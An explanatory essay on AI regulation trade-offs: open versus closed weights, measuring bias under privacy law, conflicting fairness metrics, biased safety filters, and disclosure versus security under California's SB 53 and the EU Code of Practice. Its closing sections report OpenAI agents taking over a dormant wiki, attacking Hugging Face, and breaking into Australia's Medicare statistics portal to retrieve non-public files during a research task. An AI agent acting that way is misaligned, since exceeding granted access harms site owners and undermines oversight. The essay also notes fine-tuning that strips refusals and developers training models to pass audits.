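# How policymakers weigh openness, bias and catastrophic risk in AI regulation

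## The goals of AI regulation and how they come into conflict

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to find out how AI systems work, to stop them from treating some groups of people worse than others, and to prevent disasters. Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford University, has pointed out a conflict between these goals. People who worry mainly about bias will want companies to publish the inner workings of their models so that researchers can audit them, while people who worry mainly about catastrophe will want companies to keep the models closed.

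This wording of the remark comes from Farahany (2025), who paraphrased Ho's 2023 workshop talk for her law students at Duke University in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*. By her account, Ho added that neither camp had evidence for its position. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article that Ho co-wrote, makes a similar point. It contrasts a "speculative risk" that AI might destroy humanity, which could justify limits on open models, with "concrete risks of bias", which openness makes easier to find and correct. Calling one risk "speculative" and the other "concrete" favours openness. The wording also dates from a time when the article could find little difference between Wikipedia and what chatbots had told MIT students in 2023, a comparison that cannot show what later models add.

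### Weights, open models and closed models

A modern AI model is a very long calculation whose results depend on a set of numbers, often billions of them. During training, a computer works through huge amounts of text or images and adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can make a general model good at interpreting medical notes, but it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

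An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Klyman (2023), in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 2, BLOOM, Pythia, Llama 2 and Falcon as examples. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can record or refuse it, suspend the user's account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. *Is the future of AI open or closed?*, by the workshop's organisers, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, names the main fear about each kind of model: closed models may concentrate power in a few companies, and open ones may be easier for bad actors to misuse.

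Transparency, in this debate, means disclosing information about a system to the public, a regulator or chosen auditors. Publishing a model's weights is an incomplete form of transparency because people can have the weights without knowing what data it was trained on. Bias means systematically worse treatment or accuracy for one group than for another. Guha and colleagues give the example of a bail algorithm that treats Black defendants more harshly. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic that someone designed with a model's help, a crippling cyberattack, or humans losing control over AI systems.

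People worried about bias want access to a model's weights because an auditor who has them depends far less on the company's consent. An auditor might run the same job application through a model thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name. With a closed model, this requires the company's cooperation. According to Guha and colleagues, companies limit that cooperation by demanding to review findings before publication, requiring non-disclosure agreements, or forbidding the tests in their terms of service.

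William Isaac of Google DeepMind told the 2023 workshop that model release is a gradient from fully closed to fully open. He said that very open release leaves the developer less able to steer the model, while very closed release leaves everyone else knowing less about it.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read whatever the company chooses to publish | Change or delete the model at will |
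| Access for vetted testers | Question the model on agreed terms | Watch the tests, end access, postpone the launch |
| Public service | Question the model through a website or a programming interface | Watch use, refuse requests, withdraw the model |
| Public service with fine-tuning | Also retrain a copy that stays on the company's computers | Screen the training examples, withdraw the altered copy |
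| Weights for approved recipients | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Choose the recipients and hold them to a contract |
| Weights for anyone, under a licence | Download, run and alter the model | Sue those who break the licence, if it can find them |
| Weights, data and code for anyone | Also study how the model came about, or rebuild it | Publish corrections, which users may ignore |

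A developer's control over a model drops most sharply when the weights leave its computers, because it can no longer reverse the release and has to rely on contracts and goodwill. In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but copies soon spread beyond them, and members of Congress demanded an explanation. Staged release is meant to delay this loss of control. The developer starts with a few vetted users and widens access as evidence of safety comes in.

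### Mismatch and value conflict

Guha and colleagues distinguish two ways a regulation can go wrong. The team, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examined four common proposals for the United States, which would require developers to disclose information, register their models, obtain licences or have their systems audited. The article's title refers to the "alignment problem" in AI safety, the difficulty of building a system that pursues what people actually value. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation has the same difficulty. A legislature starts from a value, turns it into an objective that can be written into a rule, and hopes the rule will produce the right behaviour.

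Regulatory mismatch, which the article also calls vertical misalignment, occurs when a break in that chain keeps a rule from reducing the harm that prompted it. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives an example. Some proposals would require licences for models that take enormous computing power to train. But one of the best-documented harms from open models is sexual abuse imagery, and the image generators used to make it take far less computing power. The imagery would therefore continue even if every large developer obeyed the licensing law.

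Value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, occurs when two policies each work as intended but get in each other's way. For example, bills meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals try to speed up AI development, while safeguards meant to make AI trustworthy often slow it down. Similarly, privacy rules that limit the collection of data on race make racial bias harder to measure.

If a restriction on open models would not reduce the harm it targets, it sacrifices openness for no benefit, so it makes sense to ask whether it would work before weighing any trade-off. Guha and colleagues therefore suggest first asking whether a harm is specific to AI. They argue that closer checks on the laboratories and suppliers that make genetic material might do more to reduce the risk of biological weapons than limits on language models would.

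The article's test for mismatch suits catastrophes less well than frequent harms. It counts a rule as mismatched when the rule lacks "a substantial likelihood" of reducing the harm. That is a sensible standard for frequent harms such as biased hiring, where a rule that usually fails is a poor rule. But a measure with a one-in-ten chance of averting a pandemic would fail the test, and many people would still want it. The article also leaves politics aside, though it concedes that an imperfect law may be the best that legislators could pass.

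### Why the conflicts surface late

Official documents often list these goals together, even though they readily conflict, because a list commits nobody to anything. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) made this complaint early, in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, when companies, professional bodies and parliaments were publishing one set of AI principles after another. They observed that almost everyone can agree that AI should serve "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase carries few if any real commitments. They asked the field to study tensions instead, meaning cases where it appears necessary to give up one value to realise another.

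Whittlestone and colleagues gave the example of a British House of Lords committee, which had declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. People might die if this principle blocked a program that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but cannot explain how, even though the principle sounds hard to oppose in general terms. The researchers warned that such principles can make a debate look settled when their drafters have only postponed it.

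Guha and colleagues argue that legislative proposals expose more conflict between goals as they become more concrete. In their discussion of registration, the conflict appears when someone has to specify which models belong on a public register of dangerous models, even though the general idea seems to serve both transparency and safety.

- A legislature could require registration of models capable of catastrophic harm, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that property. Fine-tuning or added software can also make a model more capable after the regulator has cleared it.
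- It could use size or training computation as a stand-in. Smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, however, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold.
- A low threshold brings in a flood. Hugging Face, a website on which developers share models, already held more than 120,000 when the article went to press, and even a small fraction of them could overwhelm a registry.
- The burden would fall partly on academic and open-source researchers, whose work supplies much of what anyone knows about large models.

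A register meant to inform the government could therefore leave it knowing less. The article classes this as a mismatch because the register defeats its own purpose. It is also a value conflict for a legislator who wanted the register to prevent catastrophes and also wants outsiders to study AI. Neither problem is apparent from the proposal that "developers should register dangerous models".

Guha and colleagues argue that a law containing only general principles leaves the choice between conflicting goals to companies, which have their own interests, and to civil servants, whose authority to make it courts may question. Congress could instead settle the details itself, but they note that disagreement over those details could lead it to do nothing, as it had on comprehensive privacy legislation for a decade. Software engineers face the same difficulty. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026),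 a paper on ethics for software engineers, finds that principles can still conflict, leaving it unclear which takes precedence.

### Three kinds of conflict

Policymakers need to know what kind of conflict they face before they can decide what to do about it. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguished strict trade-offs, in which more of one value always means less of the other, from contingent ones, which arise from the present state of technology or society. They thought many tensions in AI were contingent. Sorting the contingent trade-offs by what would resolve them is useful for policy.

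Two goals truly conflict when no policy can achieve both, however well funded or drafted. For example, once anyone can download a model, nobody can recall it. Policymakers then have to rank the goals or decide how much of one to give up for the other.

In a resource conflict, two compatible goals compete for money, staff or political attention. The same few people would have to pursue both. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, and that a US Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney while requesting 24 full-time staff. A new agency for advanced AI could worsen the shortage by hiring experts away from the bodies that already police discrimination in housing and employment. Legislative time is also limited, and a parliament that devotes its one AI bill to catastrophic risk may not return to bias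 for years. More funding, or a decision about what to do first, would ease such a conflict without policymakers having to declare one goal less important.

A design conflict comes from how a particular rule works, and a better rule or technique removes it. Suppose a law requires a new audit each time a company updates its system. The audits support accountability, but they also discourage quick repairs, including repairs to safety faults. Guha and colleagues recommend limiting audits to specific uses and not requiring a new one for every change, which would keep most of the scrutiny while allowing quick repairs. Technical research can also remove a design conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues cite work on models that are both accurate and easier to interpret, which researchers took up because the two aims had seemed incompatible.

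A conflict between two goals is a resource conflict if it would disappear once the regulator had all the money and staff it could use. If it would persist, the next step is to look for a different rule or method that serves both goals. Only if that search fails is there reason to call it a true conflict, and that conclusion is provisional because a solution may exist that nobody has found yet. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) lists transparency versus security among the trade-offs that technical fixes alone cannot resolve. Even if that is right, new institutions might resolve it, so the claim does not show that this is a true conflict.

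Whether the goals conflict also depends on how they are described. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a companion report to the paper by Whittlestone and colleagues, attributes tensions to how values are pursued through particular technologies, rather than to the values themselves. In Ho's example, public download and recall exclude each other, but they are means to the goals of finding bias and preventing catastrophe. An auditor may be able to find a good deal of bias with supervised access to a closed model. Insofar as that works, part of the conflict comes from how access is designed, and the rest is partly about resources, because somebody has to pay and train the auditors.

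The two worries also match the two policies less neatly than the remark suggests. Guha and colleagues argue that open research also helps safety, by letting far more experts look for a model's faults. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies attacks on the safety filters of language models, told the 2023 workshop that nothing guarantees closed models are more secure than open ones. A person who fears catastrophe above all could accept both points and still favour closed models, because a company can respond to a fault found in a closed model but cannot take back the copies of an open one.

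## Reducing bias against protecting privacy, accuracy and safety

A government agency needs to know which applicants are Black to find out whether it turns them down more often than white applicants, but privacy law often prevents it from asking. US policy nevertheless presents reducing bias and protecting privacy side by side. *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024), a recommendation from the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), quotes an executive order's principle that federal AI should respect the laws on "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties".

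### Measuring bias without knowing people's race

The obstacle is data minimisation, the principle of collecting only the personal data that a task requires. An agency can pay a benefit without knowing the recipient's race, so it should not ask. The US federal government has worked this way since the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, partly to prevent a central file on every citizen. The Act limits agencies to information they need for their official purposes and restricts what they may share with each other. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency that wants to add a question to a form usually has to invite public comments and get approval from the White House budget office.

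In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equally. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 25 plans that agencies filed under the order and found that 21 listed missing demographic data as an obstacle. Far fewer contained a definite remedy. Eight agencies committed to changing their forms, four proposed linking their records to data held by others, two planned surveys and one was estimating race statistically. Thirteen gave only partial or generic descriptions of their planned changes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the assessment requirement but left the privacy statutes in place.

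Gupta and colleagues also studied ten large agencies in detail and found that none systematically collected demographic data it could link to the performance of its programmes. The housing department had data on the race of people who received its disaster grants but not of those it refused, so nobody could tell whether it refused one group more often. Into the 2020s, officials in the food stamp programme guessed applicants' race by looking at them if they had not stated it. The tax service indicated that it could not link its records to census data without a change in the law.

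Privacy law only partly explains why organisations lack demographic data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed to stop discrimination, long barred lenders from asking most applicants about race. That may keep a loan officer who never meets an applicant from discriminating, but a model can infer race from an address or a name. Gupta and colleagues also document cases in which organisations resisted collecting data because they feared lawsuits or bad publicity if it revealed bias. Private companies mostly prefer not to hold such data because they have no other business use for it, according to *AI vs. privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

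Gupta and colleagues describe six ways for an agency to obtain data on race:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record linkage | The agency matches its records to census or social security data | Statutes may forbid it, and some matches will be wrong |
| Voluntary question | The application form includes an optional question | People who answer may differ from those who do not |
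| Compulsory question | Applicants have to answer | Some people may not apply |
| Imputation | A statistical method estimates race from names and postcodes | The estimates can be biased and are hard to check |
| Sample survey | Researchers question a random sample of recipients | It is expensive, especially for small groups |
| Visual observation | Officials write down what they think they see | It is unreliable |

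Several of these methods would let an agency measure bias with little loss of privacy. A survey, for example, can ask about people's race without recording it in their benefit files. Gupta and colleagues recommend that only the team assessing a programme should see demographic data, not the officials deciding claims. They also want faster approval for collecting it. Most of this conflict therefore depends on how agencies design the collection and handling of data, though they also lack the staff and computer systems for the work.

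Public opposition seems a smaller obstacle than agencies fear. The researchers read all 531 responses to a government consultation on the order and found almost universal support for better data. But the respondents were people and organisations that chose to comment on an order about racial equity, so their responses cannot show what everyone else thinks.

No redesign would remove the conflict entirely. Some people object to the government holding any record of their ethnicity, however well it guards the record. Differential privacy, the strongest technical protection, also works least well for small groups. It adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Noise that shifts a count by ten people barely matters in a group of 1,000, but it can hide what is happening to a group of 20. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which differential privacy reduced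 accuracy more for racial minorities and rural communities. An agency can add less noise, but Guha and colleagues warn that with little enough noise there is effectively no protection, so a law that merely requires differential privacy may achieve nothing.

### The European Union's exemption for bias testing

The European Union has tried to resolve the same conflict with an exception. Its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the ordinary rules cover them. Article 10(5) of the 2024 EU AI Act added an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It applied only to providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, and only for "high-risk" systems, which include many used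 for hiring or credit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Organisations that use high-risk systems can now rely on it too, as can providers and users of any other AI system or model. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of a service. Processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and an organisation has to meet six conditions:

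- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
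- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions protect privacy but make it harder to check systems for bias. If no other party may see the data, outside researchers will struggle to check a company's claim that its system is fair. A company that must delete the data after correcting a bias may also have to collect it again after retraining its model to learn whether the bias has returned.

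Article 4a also does not require those who gain the added permission to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for it, but only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Until then, they can use the exception to prepare.

Before the wider exception became law, the administrative lawyer Nicoletta Rangone warned in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that the proposal could legitimise large datasets that companies had built in breach of privacy law. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for processing under the exception to remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards. The final text largely meets their request, because it requires strict necessity and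 applies all six conditions to the new beneficiaries. It does less to address Rangone's concern, because each company first judges what is necessary, and a regulator may not read its reasons until much later, if at all.

### Fairness measures that exclude one another

Once an auditor has the data, someone must decide what equal treatment means. Guha and colleagues note that fairness has several technical definitions, which often conflict. A dispute over COMPAS, a program that some American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and the data were consistent with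 both claims.

Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this could happen in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Her result is easier to follow with a bank that uses a model to flag loan applicants who would default. For each group of applicants:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
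- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

The formula follows from counting the people in a group of N applicants. Of these, pN would default, and the model flags TPR × pN of those defaulters. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who would repay.

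If a model catches the same share of true cases in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct, but the groups' base rates differ, then its false positive rates must differ too. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B. The model catches 80% of defaulters in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who would repay (100 of 500), but only 5% of those in group B (40 of 800).

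| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers the model flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

Applicants who would repay are four times as likely to be wrongly refused a loan in group A as in group B. The bank can close this gap only by creating a different one. To lower group A's rate of wrongful refusals to 5% while keeping its flags 80% accurate, it would have to catch only 100 of that group's 500 defaulters instead of 400. If it instead raised group B's rate to 20% while catching the same defaulters there, it would refuse another 120 people who would have repaid, and only half its flags in group B would be correct.

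In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for models that give scores. They considered three conditions for fairness. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of default in both groups. People who would default should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would repay. No model can meet all three conditions unless both groups default at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly.

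Neither money nor clever programming can remove this conflict while base rates differ and models make mistakes, but better predictions reduce the damage. If 95% of the bank's flags were correct, the two groups' false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would lose a loan by mistake.

The recorded base rates may also be wrong. Courts usually know whether someone was arrested again, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Part of the apparent difference between groups may therefore come from the records, and if so, better records would shrink the conflict.

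Lawmakers can still choose between the measures by asking which mistake does more harm. In a bail decision, a false positive can jail someone who would have committed no crime, so there is a strong case for equal false positive rates. When a model selects people for extra medical care, missing someone who needs it is probably the worse mistake, which favours equal true positive rates. A statute that forbids bias without prescribing a measure, as Colorado's AI Act did when it passed in 2024, leaves much of this choice to companies and courts.

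### The four-fifths rule and accuracy

American regulators have long used a simpler measure that ignores errors. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring process is suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If an employer hires half of the men who apply, it should hire at least 40% of the women. Guha and colleagues report that many companies use the rule as a target for their algorithms, although it is only guidance and covers just part of discrimination law. The rule has had less practical effect since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal outcomes.

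The bank's model would fail this test if regulators applied it to loans. The model approves 500 people in group A and 800 in group B, a ratio of 62.5%. To reach 80%, the bank could approve another 140 people in group A. But only 100 of the people flagged in that group would repay, so at least 40 of the new loans would go to defaulters, or about 112 if the bank picked at random. The bank could also pass by refusing another 175 people in group B, which would help nobody in group A.

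According to Guha and colleagues, companies commonly apply the rule by deleting the information that correlates most strongly with group membership. Suppose a warehouse uses a lifting test to choose workers, and more men than women pass it. A model without the test results might select men and women at more similar rates, but it would also recommend more people of both sexes who cannot do the work. Women who passed would lose the best evidence in their favour. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that a less accurate credit score is not necessarily fairer.

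Deletion is crude, and there are often better methods. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but treat groups differently. A company that compares them can choose the least unequal one without losing accuracy, though it needs demographic data to make the comparison. To that extent, the four-fifths rule and accuracy are in a design conflict, which choosing a different model can ease. They truly conflict once the company has exhausted these alternatives and can make selection rates more equal only by giving up accuracy.

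Even then, it matters what accuracy is measured against. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings counts as accurate when it agrees with the managers. If they were prejudiced, some of the accuracy lost by reducing bias is only lost agreement with their prejudice.

### Safety measures that burden some groups more

Safety filters make similar mistakes when they separate harmless text from dangerous text. Some developers remove offensive pages from their training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied a filter used to produce C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The filter discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White American English. Pages that mentioned gay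 or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed. The percentages are estimates because the researchers used software to guess each page's dialect, but errors in those guesses are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Using a word list to filter offensive material out of training data can create bias, mainly because the list ignores context. The same word can be an insult on one page and a greeting on another, so the filter can also remove harmless text written in a dialect. A model trained on little text in that dialect may understand its speakers less well.

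Tools that detect machine-written text have had a similar fault. Guha and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and others ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people tend to use a smaller vocabulary when writing in a second language.

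Many newer filters use language models, which can take context into account. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven hate speech detection systems, most of them based on language models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed, and much more about some groups than others. Because the sentences were artificial, the study does not measure how often real users run into the problem, and disagreement alone does not establish which system is right. But if results depend so heavily on the filter, a company can reduce the unequal burden by testing several and choosing well.

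Better filters will not remove the conflict completely. Chouldechova's formula applies to any tool that sorts cases into two classes, so flags that are equally accurate for two groups can still produce a higher rate of false alarms for one of them. Someone also has to decide how strict a filter should be, since a stricter one catches more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Many people would accept hundreds of wrong refusals to stop one request that might help someone start a pandemic, but that many would be much harder to justify for keeping swear words out of a chatbot.

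Developers can also check the user instead of the text. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might have to verify their identity with a government document from a country it supports before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. People without such a document lose access, whatever their intentions.

Checks that compare a face with a photograph add another source of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. The rate at which they mistook one person for another, which would mainly let impostors through, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. The rate at which they failed to recognise the right person, which would lock out legitimate users, usually varied by a factor of less than three. Algorithms have improved, and a company can accept other documents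 or have a person do the check, so the conflict comes largely from how the checks are designed.

A nationality rule, such as the US order of June 2026 that barred non-Americans from two models, excludes people deliberately, so more accurate checks would not make it treat people equally. If the aim is to stop individual criminals, nationality is a poor guide, because the rule shuts out a foreign hospital researcher and admits an American attacker. Checking each applicant's employer and purpose would probably improve safety more and discriminate less. But if the aim is to keep a capability from rival governments, equal access could conflict with safety, because a government can pressure its own citizens after they have passed individual vetting.

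## Disclosure against security

To find out whether a safety filter blocks one dialect more than another, outsiders need to know how it works or be able to test it. The same knowledge can help someone write a dangerous request that gets past the filter. Policymakers who require companies to disclose information about their models therefore have to decide how much companies must reveal, and to whom.

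### How disclosure can defeat its purpose

Guha and colleagues warn that information about an AI system can help people manipulate it or extract sensitive material from its training data. Social media platforms have long cited the risk of manipulation as a reason not to publish their moderation algorithms. Publishing the results of safety tests carries a similar risk. If a company reports that its model can find a certain kind of flaw in banking software, criminals learn which model to try. They can also copy any prompts in the report that got past the model's safeguards.

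How much an attacker gains from a report depends on what it contains and when it appears. Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, so withholding its general test scores conceals little. A working method of defeating its safeguards is far more useful to an attacker, but loses most of its value once the company has fixed the weakness. Software security researchers have long delayed publishing such details to allow time for a fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers can copy this practice only in part, because a fix that blocks one method may not block a variant of it, and nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

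Developers can also train for a published test. If auditors check for racial bias by changing the name on a job application, a company that knows which names they will use can train its model to treat those names alike while leaving it biased against people with other names. Even without cheating, published questions can spread across the internet and end up in training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, tested models on new problems written to match a well-known published set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, with drops in accuracy of up to 8%, though the most advanced models of the time showed little sign of the effect. A regulator can avoid this by publishing what a test measures and keeping the questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are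 good.

Some disclosure duties require information that nobody has. Guha and colleagues cite US federal guidelines that call for developers to "outline potential impacts or risks" of a project, which they may be unable to predict. Explaining every prediction could be ruinously expensive for a system that makes millions of predictions a day, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how interpretable a model is. Developers can more easily disclose how a model was built, but this may not reveal much. Meta trained a model called Galactica on carefully selected scientific text, and it still generated false science much as other language models did. Guha and colleagues therefore expect disclosures about performance to be more useful, such as separate accuracy figures for different groups of people. However, a developer can improve those figures by training the model specifically for the test.

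Somebody also has to check what companies disclose. US regulators gave up random checks of nutrition labels, and in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The government has struggled even to describe its own AI. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses published one. The border agency at first refused to classify its face-scanning system as AI. Guha and colleagues point out that such omissions can give readers false assurance.

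### What secrecy costs

When a company keeps its tests and results to itself, outsiders have to take its claims about bias and safety on trust. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores large developers on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the edition of December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall does not reliably measure a change in developers' behaviour.

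Companies were least open about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and what effects this had. Security concerns explain only a little of this secrecy. For example, figures on how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice would hardly help an attacker. Commercial motives, such as fear of copyright claims over training data, seem a better explanation for much of it.

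Secrecy also means that people learn of accidents late. In spring 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, took over a dormant German wiki. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it, although some employees had known for weeks. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. But events on the wiki closely paralleled those that led other OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face in July. Outsiders trying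 to learn from that attack lacked a relevant earlier case.

### Dividing information by audience

Regulators can disclose different information to different people. Much of the conflict between disclosure and security comes from treating disclosure as a choice between telling everyone and telling nobody.

| Design | Who sees what | Who can challenge an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone sees the developer's own account of its findings | Outsiders can object, but cannot tell what is missing |
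| Redacted publication | Everyone sees the document except for marked passages | Readers can question a visible gap, but only someone with the full text can judge it |
| Confidential report | The regulator sees details that the public does not | The regulator, if it has the staff and legal powers |
| Access for vetted auditors | Auditors test the model or read internal records, and may publish their conclusions | The auditors, if their contract allows them to object publicly |

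California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risk, combines public summaries, redacted documents and confidential reports. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

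A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The weakness is that developers need only publish summaries of their risk assessments, and they don't have to account for findings they leave out of a summary as they would for a redaction. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover the worst omissions if anyone discovers them.

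SB 53 gives the public no procedure for appealing a redaction. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so a researcher who doubts that a redacted passage threatens security can complain but cannot force a ruling. The five-year rule at least preserves the evidence in case the attorney general investigates.

Developers' own use of unreleased models can also be dangerous, and the law relies on confidential reports to address this. Large developers send summaries of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Reports of serious incidents are also exempt, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about them each year.

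The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on the regulator. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model above the Act's systemic-risk threshold, where extra duties begin, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a full report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company publishes a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and it may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

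The AI Office has the full report, so it can judge whether an omission from the summary was justified. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand further information and fine companies. A member of the public can request the report under the EU's access-to-documents law and challenge a refusal in court, an option that California has removed. Success is unlikely because the EU law protects commercial interests unless disclosure serves an overriding public interest.

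A regulator that receives full reports still needs experts who can tell whether they are true, and vetted auditors could fill that role. SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Large developers now only have to explain how they use outside assessors. The EU code goes further and calls for independent tests, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. In both systems the developer usually chooses the evaluator, who therefore has a reason not to offend it. Auditors working under SB 53's categories examine catastrophic risk, so the California rules do little to help outsiders looking for bias.

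### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site. The government said the agent had obtained no personal information. The dates below come mainly from emails and messages released in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

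| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 5 |
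| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes it public | 5 |

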